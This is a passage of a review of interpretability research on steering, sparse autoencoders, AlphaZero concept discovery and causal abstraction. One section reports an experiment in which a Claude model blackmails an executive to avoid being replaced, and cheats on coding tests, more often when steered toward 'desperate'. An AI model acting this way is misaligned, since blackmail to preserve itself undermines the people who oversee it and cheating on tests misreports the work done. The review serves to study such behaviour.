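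Together, the results are evidence that the score does not measure only how good the outcome was. Li and colleagues note that the results are compatible with a concept that includes expectations. A person warned of a loss might also react to it differently from someone who had not been warned.

A bad warning moved Qwen3-4B's score by about 3.4 on average. Adding the same shift to runs without a warning changed 3.8% of the model's actions. Eight control directions of equal length each changed at most 1%, so the model is sensitive to this direction in particular. But the warning itself changed about 41% of actions, so the shift reproduced less than a tenth of its effect.

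Steering at six times the natural shift changed about half of the actions. An experiment that used only this strength would have made the direction look as powerful as the warning.

The group then removed the direction at one layer in runs with a warning. The difference between the model's actions after good and bad warnings fell only from 0.313 to 0.303, even though the removal changed 8.2% of individual actions. Removing a random direction changed 0.5% of them. Qwen3-4B could therefore be steered along the direction without relying much on it at that layer to respond to a warning.

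Gemma seems to rely on its direction somewhat more. Cancelling only the part of the score that the warning had changed reduced the gap from about 0.51 to 0.45.

The researchers next trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. They then tested it again with a stronger removal at three layers and a different measure of the gap between good and bad warnings.

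| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without removal | 0.239 | 0.113 |
| Gap after removal | 0.235 | 0.091 |
| Reduction | 2% | 19% |

The reduction before training could be due to chance. Training also halved the gap, so the percentages exaggerate the contrast. The absolute effect of removal still grew about fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. The direction also became much better at predicting the reward still to come. In runs that reported only the landing position, its share of the explained variance rose from 3% to 38%.

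Training can therefore make a model rely more on a direction it already had. How much more depends on the details of training, since a second run with smaller batches and a different schedule raised the share of explained variance to only 9%. After training, swapping the warnings still removed 70% of the difference in scores, so the direction was not a pure measure of the outcome even though the model relied on it more.

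These removals covered only the current token at one or three layers. The model could have recovered the warning from earlier tokens, so a small effect shows only that the model relied little on the direction at the places tested.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In a larger study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about how human concepts influence a model's behaviour. They looked for 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to behave as a person with those emotions might, though they do not claim that it feels anything.

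The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated attributes, they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports taking some Tylenol and feeling great. Increasing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg raised the "terrified" score in the later layers. The rest of the cheerful prompt stayed the same, so the score must have reflected the danger.

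The group also trained a separate probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. Depending on the scenario, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that scored highest on the probe had little emotional content, so the group declined to interpret what it detected as a lasting emotional state.

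Steering had large effects. In one test, an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive who was about to have it replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting it or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. In a set of programming tasks with unsatisfiable tests, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% when steered strongly towards it. Some of these transcripts showed no sign of emotion, so the vector does more than make the model write desperate words.

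These results show that the model's behavior is sensitive to the direction. The drop to 0% does not show that the model relies on it, because subtracting a fixed amount can take away more than was there. Suppose the model blackmails someone when the sum of two quantities, desperation and self-interest, exceeds a threshold, and desperation is 0 in every unedited run. Subtracting enough desperation would make it negative and stop all blackmail, even though differences in desperation had never caused any.

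Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, without steering, the "desperate" score was higher on versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began to answer. Steering along the "desperate" direction also changes the blackmail rate, so it is plausible that the unedited model relies on the direction. But the six prompts could differ in many other ways. A more direct test would set the score to the same typical value in all six versions and check whether their blackmail rates move closer together.

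The group also measured the model's preferences among 64 activities, using ratings like those in chess. Adding the directions for emotions that scored higher on preferred activities also raised the ratings. "Blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings and raised them by 212 points on average, while "hostile" had a correlation of −0.74 and lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between these values and the steering effects was 0.85.

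This is what we would expect if the model relied on the emotion vectors, but it may rely on something simpler than 35 emotions. The vectors differ mainly along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. If the model's preferences depend only on that axis, each emotion vector will predict and change them to the extent that it lies along the axis. The strength of steering also matters. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, so its effect needs to be compared with the effect of the shifts that activities cause on their own.

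Pleasantness alone cannot explain the blackmail results, because adding the "happy" direction and adding the "sad" direction both reduced blackmail. But the "desperate" direction could still represent a situation instead of an emotion. In another example, its score rose when the model detected how much of its text allowance it had used. The score may track the combination of an urgent goal and few options, which often accompanies desperation in stories. Li and colleagues mention a similar alternative from Peiris (2026), that such representations track the context. Comparing scores on stories about a desperate character with no deadline and a calm character facing one could separate the emotion from the situation.

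The word "emotion" also brings in expectations from psychology. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds partial support for the study's claim but raises two objections. In people, the same emotion can have quite different neural patterns on different occasions, whereas the study found consistent patterns in Claude. Emotions in people and animals also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and the paper finds that Claude's representations change its output without doing this. Both objections concern whether "emotion" is the right word, so they don't affect the evidence that the vectors can change what the model does.

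### Correct verdicts behind wrong answers

Whether a model relies on a direction also depends on which output a researcher measures. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. Half were, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, and also worked on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

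The model answered "yes" every time, but it did not entirely ignore validity. It gives "yes" and "no" each a score, and the gap between them was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Its bias towards "yes" was so strong, at 4.6 standard deviations, that "yes" always had the higher score.

This makes steering results easy to misread. Suppose someone adds a direction that lowers every "yes" score by the same amount, whether or not the conclusion is valid. If the gaps for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means that the best such shift raises accuracy from 50% to about 81%. The model would seem to have learned to reason, but the steering would only have corrected a bias. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can appear to repair reasoning when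 it only changes how often the model gives each answer. A direction that represented validity should move the scores for valid and invalid conclusions further apart.

In other cases, a model relies on a nuisance. For example, language models, like people, tend to judge an argument as valid when its conclusion is plausible. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that models represent validity and plausibility linearly and that the two representations are strongly aligned, so adding a "validity" direction is likely to add some plausibility too.

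*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested removal on syllogisms that varied validity and believability separately. Removing the believability direction raised Qwen3's accuracy to 100% and eliminated the difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Adding a validity direction did not. The improvement suggests that Qwen3 had been relying on believability and could judge validity without it. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because it would normally lower accuracy. The same removal could not help Llama-2, which answered "no" to every syllogism.

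## Comparing human concepts with features found without labels

In every test described so far, a person named the concept first and then looked for it in the network. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, using a method that divides up the activations without concept labels and then checking whether its divisions match human concepts. The usual method is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE).

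### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its *dictionary*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out its parts:

1. The *encoder* computes a value for every feature in the dictionary, f = σ(Wh + b). W and b are learned, and σ turns negative values into zero. A feature is active on an input if its value is above zero.
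2. The *decoder* multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant. The sum is the reconstruction ĥ.
3. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f). The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) grows with the number or size of the active features, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

For GPT-2 Small, where an activation has 768 numbers, the group's SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features. Only about 40 were active at a time.

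The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not depend on what the network does with the activation. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, and "blue" adds (1, 0) to it while "square" adds (0, 1). An SAE with two features can learn these two directions. An SAE with three features can also learn "blue square", with the direction (0.71, 0.71).

| Input | Activation | SAE with two features | SAE with three features |
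|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | blue = 1 | blue = 1 |
| Red square | (0, 1) | square = 1 | square = 1 |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | blue = 1, square = 1 | blue square = 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but on a blue square the larger one has one active feature instead of two, and a total value of 1.41 instead of 2. Its loss is therefore lower, even though the layer represents colour and shape separately.

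The "blue" feature of the larger SAE is also off for blue squares. Its encoder can do this by subtracting the second number from the first. Researchers call this *absorption*. A specific feature represents some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover, and the general feature stays off for them. Someone who looked only at "blue" would conclude that the network does not represent the colour of squares, and deleting the feature would not remove the colour from the network's representation of blue squares.

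### Features depend on the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicates it. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

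Many other features were finer versions of existing ones, a pattern called *feature splitting*. In an earlier study, a smaller SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

To look for combinations like "blue square", the group trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The "Albert Einstein" direction became a mixture that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the simpler features picked the right original from five options 73% of the time. But the simpler features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of the "Albert Einstein" direction may be specific to him.

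The group concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommends trying several sizes for each task. Dictionary size is therefore a human choice that affects the result, like the choice of comparison images for a CAV.

The features also need names, which reintroduces human concepts. Usually a language model describes each feature after reading the texts that activate it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description predicts when a feature is active but does not confirm what the feature does in the network. They cite evidence that such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

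### SAEs and labelled directions on the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with methods that use labelled examples, on sets of 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. The methods that used labels learned from 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

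The steering score, which ranged from 0 to 2, combined a language-model judge's ratings of whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model (detection) or prompting (steering) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
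| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |

Poor descriptions explain much of the SAEs' weakness at detection. Using the labelled texts to choose a feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. However, counting words did almost as well, so these texts were easy to tell apart without looking inside the model. In the training data, one language model wrote the texts with the concept and another wrote those without it, so the methods that used labels could also have learned differences in style.

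Better detection did not bring better steering. The probe was among the best detectors, but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs are better than this comparison suggested. They named features using tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they named a feature "baseball" if it was active on many words in posts tagged "baseball" and on few words elsewhere. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

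The two results are compatible because *AxBench* sampled features from the existing descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches per site from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Their result shows that some features match a human concept and can produce it in the model's output, but not that a typical feature does or that a typical concept has such a feature.

### Sentences with known concepts

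Ordinary text doesn't come with a complete list of the concepts it contains, so it is hard to tell whether a feature represents one concept or several. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating sentences from grammar rules. They knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained SAEs and probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for about 382,000 of these sentences.

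For each concept, they looked for the single feature that correlated with it most strongly. Probes beat SAEs at this until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Encouragingly, most of the SAE features predicted only one of the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

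If a feature predicts only tense, we might expect changing it to change only tense. To test this, the group set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest value in training and used probes on the model's final layer to measure what changed. Their *selectivity* score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts.

The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the training data. Each concept value, such as "past tense", is compared with seven to nine values of other concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 therefore means that steering towards the past tense moved each of those other values about half as much as it moved the tense.

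Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another, and each must have moved several concepts by itself. Steering at five times the highest training value may have contributed to this, since that is far outside the normal range.

Another possible reason comes from Arad and colleagues (2025), whom the group cites. They found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Jørgensen and Hansen's results fit this explanation less well. They had filtered out features with little effect on the output, but removing that filter made only a modest difference.

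### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An unlabelled method may also find distinctions that people have no word for. The best-known attempt to find such distinctions used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), had used labelled probes to find many human chess concepts in the program's activations. It also used an unlabelled method, which found several patterns that people could interpret. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so it cannot have copied these concepts from people.

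Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked:

1. They collected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the group searched for a direction v with few non-zero entries on which the chosen continuation scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.
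3. They tested whether the concept was *teachable*. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted v, then checked whether it chose the final version's moves in new positions of the same kind. The requirement that this student start out agreeing on fewer than 20% of moves eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tested whether the concept was *novel* by trying to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games and from those in human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

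Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions. The students trained on the concept's positions also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

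| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

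In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance, and only then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying it and 2 of 4 afterward.

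Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, but consider this less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A second set of puzzles, drawn from AlphaZero's games but unrelated to the concepts studied, would help test this. If the players improved just as much on those, they would have learned AlphaZero's general style.

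Even a clear improvement would show only that the positions have something in common that people can learn, not that AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing whether AlphaZero uses a direction, but with known human concepts. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, especially when the direction classified new positions accurately.

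### New words for machine concepts

The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop move as a mix of tactics, strategy and prevention, and warn that their description may not fully capture it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for such cases, and also for concepts that look familiar. Researchers who call a unit the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. Calling the machine's version something like "sentiment-M" would remind them that it may differ from the human concept.

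One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. The paper replies that people cannot combine long descriptions as easily as they combine "house" and "boat" into "houseboat". Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. The paper predicts that models' concepts will diverge from human ones once models surpass people, as AlphaZero did.

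To create such a word, the researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example is a prompt containing the word, with a preferred and a rejected response.

For one word, they had the model Gemma rate its own responses, and used the highest-rated as preferred and the lowest-rated as rejected. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" or "extremely not" this new kind of good. Gemma answered the first request with a recipe in effusive language and refused the second, warning about hazardous ingredients. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the first and 3.2 for the second.

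The refusal is informative because refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-rated responses, and training had never used the word in the negative. Still, the word has the same specificity problem as a CAV, because it captures whatever separates the two sets of responses, which could include length or tone as well as quality.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a prompt and measuring whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", words that look unrelated to people but change the model's behaviour in a similar way. Such a synonym can pass the test without helping a person understand the new word.

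### When labelled and unlabelled methods agree or disagree

If an SAE trained on general text has a feature that matches a direction found from a researcher's labelled examples, those examples cannot be the only source of the direction. However, in a dictionary of 131,000 features, the best match for almost any set of labels will look fairly good. Researchers should therefore choose the feature on one set of examples and measure the match on another.

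Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. In the two-number network, a and b have a correlation of 0.9 and the output depends only on a. The direction along which the activations vary most, found without labels, is (0.71, 0.71). Its cosine with the labelled mean-difference direction for b is 0.999. The two directions almost match even though the output doesn't depend on b, because the correlation between a and b shapes both.

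When no feature matches a concept, the mismatch is hard to interpret. The SAE may have split the concept across several features, absorbed part of it into another feature or been too small to include it. Mueller and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover all four of their concepts almost perfectly from the full set of SAE features, even though single features often matched them poorly. Researchers should try combinations of features and several dictionary sizes before concluding that a model lacks a concept. Methods that don't use labels can also group things that people treat as separate. For example, Joad and colleagues found core features shared by all eleven kinds of refusal.

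The most useful differences between the two methods are on particular inputs. On a blue square, a labelled "blue" direction gives a high score, while the "blue" feature of the three-feature SAE is off. A researcher can change blue squares and blue circles to red and compare how each change affects the network's output. If the effects are the same, the later layers probably treat blue the same way in both shapes, and the mismatch comes from the SAE. If the effects differ, the network itself may distinguish blue squares from other blue things.

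## Whether a model has one correct set of variables

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers, instead of one concept at a time. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a short algorithm with named steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network should have the same effect on the answer. When a hypothesis passes, its concepts have a role in a working account of the computation, but another hypothesis with different concepts might pass too.

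### Swapping one step of a calculation

Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method in 2021 with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. To test whether a particular place in the network holds x + y, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Replace the intermediate sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The algorithm now answers 9 + 3 = 12.
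3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at the chosen place.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but copy in the recorded activation. Check whether the network answers 12.

Step 4 is an *interchange intervention*. The input that supplies the copied activation is the *source*, and the other input is the *base*. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for all million pairs of inputs, the activation at the chosen place functions as the intermediate sum. In the adding network described earlier, the partial sum never reaches the output, so the answer would stay at 6 and the hypothesis would fail, even though a probe decodes the sum perfectly.

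The swap also distinguishes the information a place contains from the information later layers use from it. The chosen place might also encode z, but if the network outputs 12 rather than 15, later layers get z from somewhere else.

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

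### Searching for the matching directions

A variable may lie along a direction across several units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that answers "true" only if its inputs p and q are both true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden units are 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network answers "true" if the units' sum is more than 1.8.

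Suppose p is false and q is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Replacing the base's value of p with the source's makes the algorithm output "true".

| Copied from the source | Hidden units become | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| The first unit | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| The score along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

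The hidden layer only rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so neither unit alone equals p, but the score along the direction (0.94, 0.34) equals p exactly.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions for each variable. The method then performs many swaps and gradually adjusts a rotation of the activation space until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. Makelov and colleagues used this method on GPT-2.

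The group trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results reached 100% accuracy in the first layer. Searching through sets of whole units gave a best match of 60%. An algorithm whose variable was the first object's identity stayed at about 50%, which is chance, so the test can reject hypotheses.

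A second result shows that a perfect score doesn't prove the network has computed the variable being tested. The group trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for "the first word implies the second" scored 100%. But within the directions matched to that variable, the group found separate parts for the two words, which passed the same kind of test in up to 98% of cases. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swap can succeed before the network has computed that relation. In the network that compared objects, a similar search for the identity of the first object failed, which suggests that this network had computed whether the objects matched.

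### Several algorithms can pass

A network can match more than one algorithm perfectly. Suppose a hidden layer copies x, y and z into three units, and the output adds all three in one step. The table shows swaps from the source (9, 5, 4) into the base (1, 2, 3) for three algorithms with different intermediate sums.

| Intermediate sum | Algorithm's answer | Direction swapped | Units become | Network's answer |
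|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 14 + 3 = 17 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (6.5, 7.5, 3) | 17 |
| y + z | 1 + 9 = 10 | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | (1, 4, 5) | 10 |
| x + z | 2 + 13 = 15 | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | (5.5, 2, 7.5) | 15 |

All three algorithms match the network on every possible pair of inputs, although the network never computes a partial sum as a separate step. If the hidden layer held only two numbers, x + y and z, the algorithms that compute y + z or x + z would fail, because those sums cannot be recovered from the two numbers. The test is therefore more informative when the network has discarded information.

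In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass such tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, including "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

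One XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each. The group first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each as a series of logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the steps of each. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

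Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the group widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

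These counts exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. The group counts the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can store the same quantity twice. XOR also has only four inputs, so apart from added noise there are just 16 combinations of base and source, and many hypotheses can fit so few cases. When the group trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding functions beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. Still, two different algorithms matched one network perfectly, which repeated storage cannot explain.

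*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under matching interventions without this establishing where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition therefore assigns each variable its own part of the network. Even under this definition, the XOR network had perfect matches in many places.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

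Distributed alignment search rotates the activation space, so every variable it finds lies along one or more directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any reversible mapping, including one that bends and rearranges the space. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

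1. The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
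5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The group considers these reasonable for language models, and proved that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights. For a single layer, the idea of the proof is as follows:

1. The inputs produce a countable set of activations, but the activation space has uncountably many points. The mapping can therefore give each activation a code, a list of numbers in which every single number identifies the input. Any variable in the algorithm can then be computed from any number in the code.
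2. A swap combines numbers from the codes of two inputs. The combined code still identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer.
3. If no ordinary input has the combined code, the mapping can send it to any unused activation that makes the network give this answer. The third assumption guarantees one such activation, and since tiny changes to it leave the answer the same, there are uncountably many. There are only countably many combined codes, so each can have its own activation.

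Every swap now succeeds because the mapping acts as a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to turn each chosen activation into its assigned answer.

The group also showed that researchers can learn such mappings in practice. They trained flexible mappings on small networks with random weights, using the task with two pairs of objects, and reached over 80% accuracy. They then tried language models with random weights on the kind of sentence that Makelov and colleagues had used, in which one of two named people gives the other something. The algorithm had one variable, whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The match was almost perfect, even though these models could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth assumption.

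### What a linear mapping can and cannot rule out

Restricting the mapping to rotations makes the test more selective. In another experiment, the group gave networks three pairs of objects. The right answer was "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C are the statements that the first, second and third pairs match. This formula is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". The group trained one network to represent the steps of the first formula and another to represent the steps of the second, then tested both algorithms on each network.

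| Steps the network was trained to use | Linear mapping, same steps | Linear mapping, other steps |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | about 100% | about 75% |
| "B", "A or C" | about 100% | about 65% |

The difference between the algorithms almost disappeared with a flexible mapping. The linear mapping picked out the right algorithm, but training had made this easier by placing each step in its own set of units.

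A search restricted to directions can only find variables that lie along directions, so its results can't fully justify the restriction. One argument for the restriction is that the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can use a variable that lies along a direction without decoding it first. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly. This is weak evidence if most researchers searched with linear methods. The paper also cites small networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear "onion" representations.

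Linear mappings can also find variables that a model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Someone could add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to later layers. A direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb would then vary with gender and also affect the verb. Swapping scores along it between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

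The group calls this a *parasite feature*. It resembles the interpretability illusion described earlier, except that the part that changes the output is active on ordinary inputs instead of dormant. They used linear mappings to find such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the gender example, you can see the mistake in the model's unedited answers, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". A parasite feature would be harder to detect if its concept happened to be correlated with the right answers on ordinary inputs.

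### Simpler mappings, new inputs or several answers

One response to the dilemma is to limit how complex a mapping can be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and proposed control tasks and several measures of complexity, but never agreed on how complex a probe should be. In the 2025 study, Sutter and colleagues found that the most complex mapping they tried on a 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm both before training and throughout it. Simpler mappings matched only later. A researcher could therefore run the same mapping on an untrained copy of the network and count only the improvement over that baseline.

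A second response is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on inputs outside that data. In the main experiment with sentences about giving, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When the group tested with entirely different names, the mapping failed on the random model. On the trained model, the flexible mapping still matched perfectly and the linear one matched fairly well. This is good evidence that the trained model contributed something that the random one did not.

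Tests on new inputs reveal when a mapping has memorised its answers, but they don't necessarily rule out a competing algorithm. The three partial sums in the earlier table all work for every input, so no test inputs can distinguish between them.

The third response is to accept several correct descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, several can be good enough. They also consider choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than an entirely different one. They suggest stricter tests in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network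 it leaves out.

Several descriptions can all be correct, depending on what they claim. For the adding network, "Swapping this direction has the same effect as swapping x + y" is true, and so is the corresponding statement about y + z. But "The network first computes x + y" is false, because the network adds all three numbers at once.

### What the available experiments can separate

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence could in principle determine its value. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should say what their evidence identifies, which is usually a group of hypotheses rather than one. They call a group of hypotheses an *equivalence class* if the available observations and interventions cannot distinguish between them.

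Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them until someone adds texts in which only one changes.

The kind of intervention also matters. In the two-number network, someone who can only push the activation along the mean-difference direction for b cannot tell whether the output depends on a, b or both. Changing b alone would show that b has no effect.

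Joshi and colleagues warn that a change to the activations that alters a model's refusal rate in tests may not have the same effect on new attacks. They also distinguish such average effects from questions about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered. Answering that question in general requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

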